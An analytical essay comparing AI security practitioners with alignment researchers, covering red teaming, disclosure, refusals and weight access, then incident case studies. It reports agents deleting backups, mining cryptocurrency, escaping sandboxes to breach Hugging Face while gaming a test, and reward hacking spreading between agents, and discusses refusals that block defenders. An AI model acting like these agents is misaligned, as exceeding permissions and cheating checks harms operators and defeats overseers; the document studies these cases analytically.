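Agha's criticism also applies less to AI security exams than to most others. He told Axios that "you only really need to get a certification when you're specializing", and these exams are for specialists. His criticism is a stronger argument against the number of competing exams than against having one at all.

### A new profession or a specialism of cybersecurity

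AI security has reached the first of Wilensky's steps, since some people now do the work full time and employers advertise for them by title. But most people who do it seem to combine it with an older security job.

The next step, setting up training schools, has begun. SANS, ISACA and CompTIA offer commercial training in AI security. *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) describes AI security as a popular new discipline at universities, though still less common than ordinary cybersecurity courses. University programmes would matter more to Wilensky's argument than another short course, because they could produce research as well as teach current practice.

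The existing professional associations cover cybersecurity as a whole. ISC2 and ISACA certified security staff long before language models and have since added AI to their work. OWASP's AI projects are more specific, but their volunteers write guidance and don't regulate who may practise. ISC2's new coalition is for employers and institutions as much as practitioners.

No licence is required to practise AI security, so anyone can use the title. The closest thing to legal protection is the US Defense Department's policy 8140, which sets qualifications for people in the department's cybersecurity jobs. Such a rule can make a certificate compulsory for some jobs, but not for the whole occupation. GIAC says it designed its AI exams to fit the policy.

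The last step is a code of ethics. ISC2 requires its members to follow one, but that code applies to security work in general and was not written to guide a specialist whose employer wants, for example, to deploy an agent that has misled its testers. The new exams include questions on ethics and responsible AI, but passing one does not commit a specialist to a duty that an association can enforce.

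Wilensky cared more about whether practitioners use their expertise on their own authority. AI security specialists can do this when they decide what an agent may access. They have much less authority over the model, because they depend on its developer to explain how it was trained and to correct what it learned. GIAC's exams have practical parts and ISC2 requires experience, which suggests that the work takes judgement as well as factual knowledge.

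AI security is therefore better described as a specialism of cybersecurity than as a new profession. ISACA says that AAISM is meant to supplement the CISM and the CISSP with knowledge of AI, and most of the jobs that SANS found are extensions of existing ones. This still separates AI security from alignment research. In Abbott's terms, the cybersecurity profession is extending its jurisdiction to AI systems, and employers accept this when they ask for its certificates.

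ISC2's entry requirements distinguish AI security from alignment research. Candidates must pass an exam and have four years of experience, at least two of them in cybersecurity. Work in AI can count towards the other two. An active CISSP meets the whole experience requirement, so a security manager who holds one needs only to pass the exam, even without ever having worked on an AI system. A researcher who had spent ten years studying why models deceive people would still need the two years in cybersecurity.

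## How the two groups' terms and priorities differ, and where they overlap or conflict

Security staff and alignment researchers train separately but use many of the same words. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists "control", "alignment" and "AI security" among the terms that different communities interpret differently. The table gives the usual meanings of eight terms, though people in both groups don't always follow them.

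| Term | What security staff usually mean | What alignment researchers usually mean |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Imitating a likely attacker against a whole system, under agreed rules | Searching for inputs or situations that make a model behave badly |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can exploit and the maker can usually fix | A weakness in what a model has learned, often with no known fix |
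| Guardrail | A filter or rule outside the model | Any safeguard, sometimes including trained refusals |
| Robustness | Working correctly under attack | Behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions, with or without an attacker |
| Incident | An event that harms or threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | Any harmful or unintended behaviour, sometimes including behaviour in a test |
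| Severity | The damage a flaw could do if someone exploited it now | How bad a behaviour could become in a more capable model |
| Control | A single safeguard, such as an access rule or a log | People's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system |
| Insider | A person with authorised access | Sometimes the model itself |

Even "alignment" has unrelated meanings. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers on AI ethics and AI safety, and quotes one that uses the word for agreement between gradients, the numbers used to adjust a model's weights during training. Readers can usually tell from context which meaning is intended. "Red teaming", "control" and "severity" cause more confusion because both groups' meanings can make sense in the same meeting.

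### Red teaming

"Red-teaming" means different things in cybersecurity and AI. In cybersecurity, people with hacking skills try to break into a specific target, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In AI, the term often means typing hostile prompts into a chatbot. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports some experts' view that this is closer to stress testing, and points out that it leaves out AI systems that don't work with language.

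Cybersecurity firms and AI researchers can mean different things by "AI red teaming". If a hospital hired a cybersecurity firm to red-team its appointments chatbot, the firm might send a receptionist a fake email, steal her password and read the patient database without using the chatbot. A group of AI researchers might send the chatbot 50,000 questions and find 40 that lead it to recommend a dangerous dose. A hospital that bought only one of these exercises would miss the problems the other would have found.

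Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Their position paper draws on a systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported planning the exercise with the client, scanning for weak points or breaking into the ordinary software around the model, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The review covers only published work, so companies' own teams may do more.

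They mainly argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves a model. They complain that AI red teams often don't say which attackers they are imitating, and may celebrate a jailbreak that extracts information anyone could find with a web search. Cyber red teams agree on rules of engagement with the client beforehand, which set out what they may and may not attack and who will report the flaws they find.

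Some researchers want to keep the two activities apart. They argue that AI differs in kind from other software and so needs its own centres for handling reports of flaws, and that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that both kinds of flaw still occur in the same system, where someone can combine them. Their argument is convincing for attacks but less so for misalignment, where there may be no outsider to imitate. They acknowledge that a misaligned model doesn't fit existing threat models well, because the software itself is the adversary, though they compare it to an insider threat. They also judged in 2025 that such models posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The following July, Mythos 5 attempted its attack on real people during a British government test.

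Employers also influence what their red teams look for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They found participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience. Two testers at outside firms described the job as simulating hackers. Staff at technology companies talked more about evaluating how a system and its users respond, and a risk expert compared the work to content moderation.

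One expert tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would pursue another company. Eleven participants in the study by Ren and colleagues said that red teaming began only after the software was built. One team got into the internal systems of a weather service and paused its sensors, and furious managers ordered it to stop. The sample was small and worked under Chinese regulation, so the keyword lists may be specific to China, but the pressure to find nothing that would delay a launch probably exists elsewhere too.

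Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, found that even AI researchers understand red teaming differently. They interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts, 15 of them doctoral students. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and judged it by how many attacks succeeded and how much of the space they covered. The other two saw it as a classification problem, in which a tester checks a model's replies against agreed labels for harmful content.

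Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this split to participants' training, with the search view coming from reinforcement learning. But only four of the 22 participants described their background as machine learning or reinforcement learning, so training can't explain most of the split. The study also excluded work on security exploits, so it can't show how a cyber red team would have answered. Nineteen participants tested only single prompts, although an attacker can use twenty messages to gradually get past a chatbot's refusals.

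Automation has made the term "red teaming" even vaguer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that a program that sends thousands of prompts and reports a success rate is hard to distinguish from an ordinary safety benchmark. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a much older sense, in which a red team challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone approved it. Such a team might have asked whether the hospital needed a chatbot to answer questions about doses.

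### Control and severity

To an auditor, a control is a safeguard that a company can list. Suppose a hospital has an agent that rearranges nurses' shifts. Its security manager can show the auditor three controls: a separate login for the agent, a log of its actions, and a rule that a senior nurse must approve every change. An alignment researcher who asks whether the hospital has control of the agent wants to know whether anyone could stop it from doing something harmful. If the senior nurse approves 300 changes a day without reading them, the hospital may not have that kind of control.

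Alignment researchers don't all use "control" the same way either. Gekker and colleagues note that it can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for machines with human-level abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* starts from the engineering sense, in which control means regulating a running system, as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. It applies the word to tools that monitor a finished AI system and intervene when it goes wrong, which is close to what a security department does.

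Severity causes a different misunderstanding, because security staff often calculate it. One older scheme, DREAD, rates a flaw on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, the score is the average of five marks out of ten, one for each factor.

Suppose a prompt injection can make a company's assistant leak a customer list. It might score 6 for damage, 9 for reproducibility, 9 for exploitability, 5 for affected users and 9 for discoverability, an average of 7.6. Now suppose a model used throughout the company very occasionally misleads the people who supervise it. This behaviour might score 10 for damage and 10 for affected users, but only 1 on each of the other counts, because it is rare, hard to find and impossible for an outsider to trigger. Its average is 4.6, so the company will fix the prompt injection first.

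An alignment researcher would object that a model that deceives people only when they are unlikely to notice will always get a low discoverability score, even though being hard to notice is part of what makes it dangerous. The behaviour may also become more common in the next model. The security manager could reply that the score is for deciding what to fix this week, and that ranking flaws by the worst imaginable outcome would put every speculative danger at the top. Both are right about the problem they are trying to solve. Khlaaf points out that DREAD and the more widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System rate individual vulnerabilities and don't model threats to the design of a whole system. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

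### What employers pay each group to prevent

A security department answers for breaches, failed audits and interruptions to the business. Nair (2026), who runs a company called Cybernetic and holds many security certificates, lists the new risks in *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems*: poisoned data, prompt injection, unpredictable outputs and drift, in which a model gets worse as conditions move away from those in its training data. She writes that "you can't patch a hallucination" and tells colleagues to learn some statistics, build a small model, study privacy law and collect evidence that will satisfy an auditor. Her study plan covers the difference between safety and security, but not deception by a model or loss of control.

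These omissions make sense for a department with a limited budget. If patients' records leak, the hospital pays for it and the security manager may lose the job. If a future model deceives its developer, the harm may be much greater, but hardly any of it will fall on that hospital. Gekker and colleagues argue similarly that AI laboratories have too little reason to pay for protection against the most capable states, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

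Alignment researchers work mainly for laboratories, charities and government institutes, which can fund work on dangers that haven't yet cost anyone money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the blackmail and self-copying seen in controlled experiments as possible early warnings of loss of control, and says reward hacking in tests is now a leading concern among test developers. It calls for tests that models can't tell from real use, control and alignment methods that still work when a model tries to undermine them, and estimates of how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

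Alignment researchers often can't fully tell a security manager who would do what, by which route and with what access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds growing experimental evidence that models can deceive, including models that recognise when they are in a test. But it concludes that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies will lead to loss of control, and that the field lacks detailed threat models. These gaps are a good reason to fund the research, but they make it hard for a company to decide what to buy.

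Security experts who work with the leading laboratories have priorities closer to those of alignment researchers. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 senior people from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen of them scored possible projects at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. The group rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents, then rules for what agents may do. Mathematical proof that a system can't take certain dangerous or "unaligned" actions ranked ninth. In a separate ranking by value for effort, studying how an AI might attack the computers it runs on came fifth.

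So this group treats a hostile model as a security problem, but its list doesn't include finding out why training produced one. The paper's authors include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may be misaligned, and staff of the security companies Irregular and Palo Alto Networks. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if people follow the paper's advice, for instance on standards for high-level red teaming, which ranked second for value. RAND had independent reviewers check for such bias, but the ranking still reflects the opinions of a small invited group.

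People's backgrounds may also affect which dangers they notice, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kakkad and colleagues tested six links between their 12 respondents' backgrounds and their concern about attacks on models. Six independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. After a standard correction, which divides the threshold by six to about 0.008, the links with education and work in security are no longer significant. Only the link with work experience in privacy still is (p = 0.001), although the paper's discussion attributes the concern to education in privacy.

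Kakkad and colleagues also tried to teach the subject. They gave 15 students two 15-minute hacking exercises. In the harder one, the student plays an insider at a bakery company who feeds a sales chatbot false examples until it misclassifies the bestselling cookie. Nine of the students had learned about attacks on websites from earlier hacking exercises, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way. After the two exercises, more of the students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students were volunteers who already liked security, so the exercises might do less for a machine-learning engineer who doesn't.

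### Methods that both groups use

Both groups test systems by attacking them, and one team can look for both safety and security risks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team did this for more than 100 products. The team used one scheme for describing threats and attacked both finished products and the models inside them. In the hospital example, a team like this could look for both the stolen password and the dangerous dose.

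Monitoring and least privilege (limits on access) also serve both groups. Suppose an agent prepares a company's payments, but a separate program releases money only to suppliers on a list the agent can't edit. The program will block a payment to anyone else, whether a hostile email prompted it or the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. A log of the attempt will help a security engineer trace the email and an alignment researcher study the agent.

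*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) divides the methods differently. It groups security with privacy, because both depend on access rules, encryption and monitoring, and safety with robustness, because both depend on constraints and on training for difficult conditions. This fairly describes where the tools came from, but an access rule can block a harmful action whether it originates with an attacker or with the agent itself.

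The two groups agree most deeply that a system should stay safe when one of its parts fails. Security engineers have long had to work around flaws they can't remove. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so manufacturers block the known attacks and add other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues, like OWASP, recommend the same approach for AI. Researchers on AI control also assume that the model may be trying to defeat its safeguards.

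That assumption changes the design, because a faulty part fails whenever the conditions for failure occur, while a model trying to get past a safeguard may wait for an opportunity. The model may also have read thousands of the company's documents, including the one that describes the monitoring. An outside attacker would usually have to break in to learn as much. Security departments have some experience with this from dishonest employees, but a model can work through the night on a hundred copies of the same task.

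### Whether to publish flaws

Security researchers generally follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the maker, allow time for a fix and then publish. Publication puts pressure on a slow company, warns customers and helps other makers check their own products. When other makers don't hear about a flaw, they can repeat it. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, researchers told OpenAI about a way to make a model reveal its training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

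Secrecy also protects bad products. If nobody had published the attacks, buyers might still trust the defences that Nasr and Carlini's team broke in 2025. Criminals share techniques among themselves, so when researchers keep a flaw quiet, the people who need to defend against it may be the only ones who don't know about it.

The case for withholding is that disclosure assumes the developer can fix the weakness, and many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Setting a deadline doesn't help in those cases. If anyone can download the model, the developer also can't correct the copies already in use, so publishing a working jailbreak could give every reader permanent access to whatever the model's refusals were protecting. There may also be more attacks to publish than defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which analyses papers cited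 in 37 overviews of AI security, argues that researchers may have less incentive to work on defences than on attacks.

Alignment researchers have a further reason for caution about publishing, which doesn't apply to a flaw in a web browser. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a detailed account of a test for deception could end up in the next model's training data, and that model might then recognise the test.

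Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unfixable weakness, such as prompt injection, as a class, and each working attack on a particular product as a separate vulnerability. This distinction settles many cases, because researchers could publish the class immediately, with advice on limiting the damage, and wait longer before publishing the individual attacks. Customers need to know that an email can hijack their assistant, but few need the text of that email. Cases are harder when other researchers need the exact attack to check a claim, or when the developer does nothing with the extra time.

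### Refusals that also block defenders

A hospital engineer installs a security patch and wants to know whether it works. The surest test is to attack the vulnerability the patch should have fixed, so the engineer asks an AI model to write a program to do it. A criminal who wants to break into hospitals that haven't installed the patch would ask for the same program, perhaps in the same words. A model that refuses the criminal will also refuse the engineer, unless it can tell them apart some other way.

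Defenders can argue that refusals mostly stop honest people. A criminal can lie about their purpose, try a jailbreak or use a downloaded model with its refusals trained away, while an engineer who follows the rules will give up. Security professionals have long made attack tools public, including collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit that anyone can use. Sinha and colleagues think such tools favour defenders on balance, even though criminals also use them. They also complain that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect researchers who test in good faith. An engineer who persists after a refusal may therefore risk losing their account.

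The case for refusing is that a capable model does more than existing hacking tools. Someone who uses Metasploit needs to understand networks, but a model can supply the knowledge as well as the program, to thousands of people at once. It can also write an attack in minutes, while a hospital may need weeks to test and install a patch on machines that keep patients alive. For alignment researchers, the principle matters too, because if a developer can't make a model keep to a limit on hacking, there is less reason to trust its limits on anything worse.

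The AI Security Institute found that downloadable models catch up with the best private ones at hacking within months, so refusals only delay criminals' access to this ability. The delay is useful only if defenders find and fix security holes in that time, and they could use the best models to do so.

This is a reason to give verified defenders a less restricted model before everyone else, as developers have begun to do with limited releases. But verification costs money and favours organisations that the developer already knows. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used in every hospital may not get access as easily as a national security agency will, though a flaw in that software could do as much damage as one in a famous product.

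### Protecting weights or letting outsiders examine them

Security specialists want as few people and machines as possible to have access to a model's weights. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant device for storing weights eighth. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is using it. The experts also favoured adapting government background checks for staff with access to sensitive systems.

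Supporters of outside examination argue that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own models. An examiner who can only chat with a model sees how it behaves when questioned, which is when a deceptive model would behave well. With the weights, the examiner could look at the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Publishing the weights would let researchers anywhere do this and check one another's results. It would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer could never take the weights back.

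Few people on either side want the extreme version of their position. The same experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh, between the two hardware projects. An auditor can send programs to run on the developer's protected machines and take away only the results. A ten-megabyte report contains at most one hundred-thousandth as much data as a model with a trillion one-byte weights. The developer would have to check that the reports from many visits, taken together, didn't reveal something more useful than raw weights, such as a secret training method.

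This arrangement protects the weights well but leaves the developer in control of access. The developer can choose friendly examiners, limit their time and watch what they try. Examiners may also soften their reports in the hope of being invited back.

The conflict will probably get worse as security improves. Gekker and colleagues estimate that laboratories could reach RAND's third security level in about a year and the fourth in two to three. The fifth, meant to stop the most capable states, would take at least five years and require isolated facilities. A foreign academic who can examine a model in a company's office today might not be allowed into such a facility. If governments help build these facilities, they could require space and clearances for independent examiners from the start, which would be much easier than adding them later.

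### How far researchers have measured the separation

No published study appears to have counted how often security and alignment researchers work together. The best-known figure is for collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. It comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, who include alignment in AI safety. AI ethics deals with matters such as bias and accountability.

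One study searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model, and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. It labelled authors by the keywords their papers matched and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results make the divide between safety and ethics look less stark. Of the 4,564 authors in their network, 2,328 matched keywords from both fields. They emphasise that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of that concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. They also found that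 five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics.

Their data can't be used to answer the same question about security and alignment, because they counted much of AI security as safety. Their safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection", "red teaming" and "guardrails", and one of the twelve conferences is about secure and trustworthy machine learning, but they told the language model to exclude papers on protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. A specialist in prompt injection and a specialist in deceptive models would therefore both count as safety researchers, and a paper they wrote together would count as evidence that safety researchers work mostly with each other.

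The review that Sinha and colleagues cite comes closer. It found that AI and cyber red teams mostly work independently, with their own conferences, researchers and resources. But it covers only red teaming, and many AI red teams have nothing to do with alignment.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives some idea of the gap in vocabulary. It found that 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but most were unfamiliar with more specialised ideas such as instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bostrom's argument about machines acquiring resources. The AI safety researchers in the survey knew less about some technical parts of machine learning. The survey didn't single out security staff, who may know less about alignment than AI experts do, since their exams hardly mention it.

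A proper count would need to include the main security conferences, which Roytburg and Miller left out, and to distinguish work on attackers from work on what models learn. It would still miss most of the security profession, because practitioners, such as those who configure a hospital's AI agents, seldom write papers.

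## Risks from AI agents that neither group clearly owns

When an AI agent does damage without an attacker, people may disagree about whose problem it is. A risk is unowned if no single person or team has the duty to deal with it, the authority to change what causes it, and the skill to know what to change. With AI agents, all three often exist, but in different departments or even different companies.

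### An agent that deletes the backups

OWASP's rogue-agents entry mentions an agent that deletes backups to save money. Suppose this happens at an online furniture shop that spends $60,000 a month on cloud computing. The product team, which runs the website, gives an agent an administrator's login and tells it to cut the bill by 15% without slowing the site. The agent finds database backups that cost $7,000 a month and no program has opened for a year. It deletes them, cancels the job that makes new ones, switches off idle test machines that cost $2,500 a month, and reports a saving of nearly 16%. Five weeks later a faulty update corrupts the order database, and the shop has no backup to restore it from.

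Nobody attacked the shop, and the agent used only permissions that the shop had given it.

| | What they would see | What they could change | What they might get blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | An authorised account deleting files | The agent's permissions | Allowing the login |
| Product team | A lower bill and a working website | The agent's instructions | Careless wording |
| Compliance office | A backup policy and last year's audit | The policy and how often anyone checks it | Not noticing that the backups had gone |
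| Model's developer | Perhaps nothing | The model's training | Selling a model that does this |
| Alignment researcher | A goal that left out something the shop cared about | Nothing at the shop | Nothing |

The security team's tools look for stolen passwords, logins from unusual places and data leaving the company. Criminals often delete backups before demanding a ransom, so the team may well have an alarm for mass deletions. But someone may have exempted this agent because its job includes clearing out storage.

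The compliance office has the clearest duty. If the shop's policy requires 90 days of backups, the office will have to explain to an auditor why there are none. But it checks once a year and cannot stop an agent.

The developer may have promised not to read its customers' sessions. If it does read this one, it will see that the agent finished its task and the customer was pleased. If it also trains on customers' ratings, this session will reinforce deleting backups.

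An alignment researcher would recognise the problem when an AI agent deletes a shop's backups while following an instruction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase for much the same reason. An instruction names one goal and leaves out many things that people take for granted. The researcher would want to know whether the agent understood what backups are for. If it didn't, it needs more knowledge. If it did, and deleted them because nobody had told it not to, it has learned to treat whatever its instructions leave out as expendable. The shop's logs may not show which explanation is correct, and the shop probably doesn't employ anyone who would try to find out.

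The lost orders and the model's behaviour are separate problems. The security team could have prevented the loss by blocking every account from deleting recent backups. But nobody at the shop can correct the model's behaviour, so the same agent might cancel the insurance next month to save money.

### Alibaba's mining agent

The developers of ROME, an Alibaba agent for programming tasks, had a similar surprise during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team took it for an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network or a break-in.

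But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had, on its own, used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and once opened a connection through which someone outside could have controlled a server. Neither was part of any task it had been given.

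Security equipment detected the problem, but the people who trained the model worked out the cause, using logs that a security department wouldn't normally read. To fix it, they collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built opportunities for it into ordinary programming tasks, such as a shortcut that meant altering protected system files. They then prepared examples of the same kinds of task done safely, for use in further training.

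*Let It Flow* calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that it helped the agent towards some goal. But the team says the tasks didn't require mining, so the cause is still rather unclear.

Responsibility for ROME was easy to assign because the team that ran the agent could also retrain it. A customer renting the same model could have blocked the traffic and perhaps traced it to the agent, but would have had to ask someone else to correct the model.

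### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents developed by another company were caught inside the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for anyone to download. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its security monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out the alerts that matter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a system of agents that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

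When its investigators asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, a problem that defenders complain about. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it through flaws in an internal store of software packages. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

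OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour three times before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
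| 5 July | The package store had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity at OpenAI, and staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised the credentials |

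On 5 July OpenAI's staff responded roughly as a good security team would to a compromised server. They also told JFrog, which makes the package software, about the flaw. But they had repaired the software without changing the agents' behaviour, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, although responders had identified it on 27 June. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

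Explaining the agents' behaviour took a different kind of work. OpenAI went back through its training records and found that cheating had become more common as training went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. The test made the problem worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

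OpenAI let in outside investigators too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and none took payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. OpenAI describes agents that looked for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. If they are right, removing the impossible tasks might have helped, while hiding the answers better would not have made much difference.

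The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so the account of who knew what in June comes from OpenAI.

Several teams worked on the repairs. Hugging Face secured its own systems and JFrog worked on patches. OpenAI's security staff isolated its research machines more strictly from the internet, and the people who train its models are penalising unsafe behaviour in more of the training. OpenAI also stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though it designed that system knowing what had happened.

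*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error in tests built by an outside partner had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching old records, but its first search missed one from January 2026, which came to light only in August.

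Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written before the company had announced the fourth case, blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An incident form that allowed only one cause would have left out either the security failure or the alignment problems.

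### Cheating that spreads between agents

Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding the message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how one agent's misconduct affects others, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

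When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each teammate's last submission and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results for other models varied a good deal. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to only 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

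Agents could also start cheating without an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 did. A product manager might write such a sentence without realising that it could encourage cheating.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat themselves. A security team would probably regard the reviewer as an excellent safeguard because it stopped nearly every violation, and would have no particular reason to ask what other agents had learned from the rejected work.

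Honest agents had more effect. When a team had one cheater and nobody posted a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When a teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid chose where to place the first cheater but not who cheated afterwards, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments that changed only a label in the record.

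A threat model built on outside attackers misses all of this, because every agent has a proper login and is meant to read the shared record. A filter for prompt injections would find nothing, because the record contains another agent's code and no planted instruction. Testing each agent alone would also miss most of the problem. If the company treated everything its agents write as untrusted, as it would a stranger's email, the agents couldn't build on one another's work, which is the reason for having a team of them.

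The experiments don't show how often this happens in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. In one experiment, agents finished a first problem and then got a second one with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when the agents in the large networks got a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

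### What happens to a report about an agent

If the furniture shop works out what its agent did, and the agent is an OpenAI product, the shop could report the incident to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* describes OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which takes reports of abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Staff from this programme and OpenAI's security bounty decide which team should handle each report. An agent's harmful actions can qualify even if the rules don't list them, so the deleted backups might be eligible.

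The shop would still have trouble proving its case. When an attacker has hijacked an agent, the bounty requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward of $7,500 is for serious, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear steps for fixing them. Suppose the agent deletes backups in one of every 200 cost-cutting jobs. The shop could run the job all week without seeing it happen again, but if OpenAI's customers ran 10,000 such jobs a month, about 50 of those jobs would delete backups. The shop would also struggle to recommend a fix for behaviour the model learned in training.

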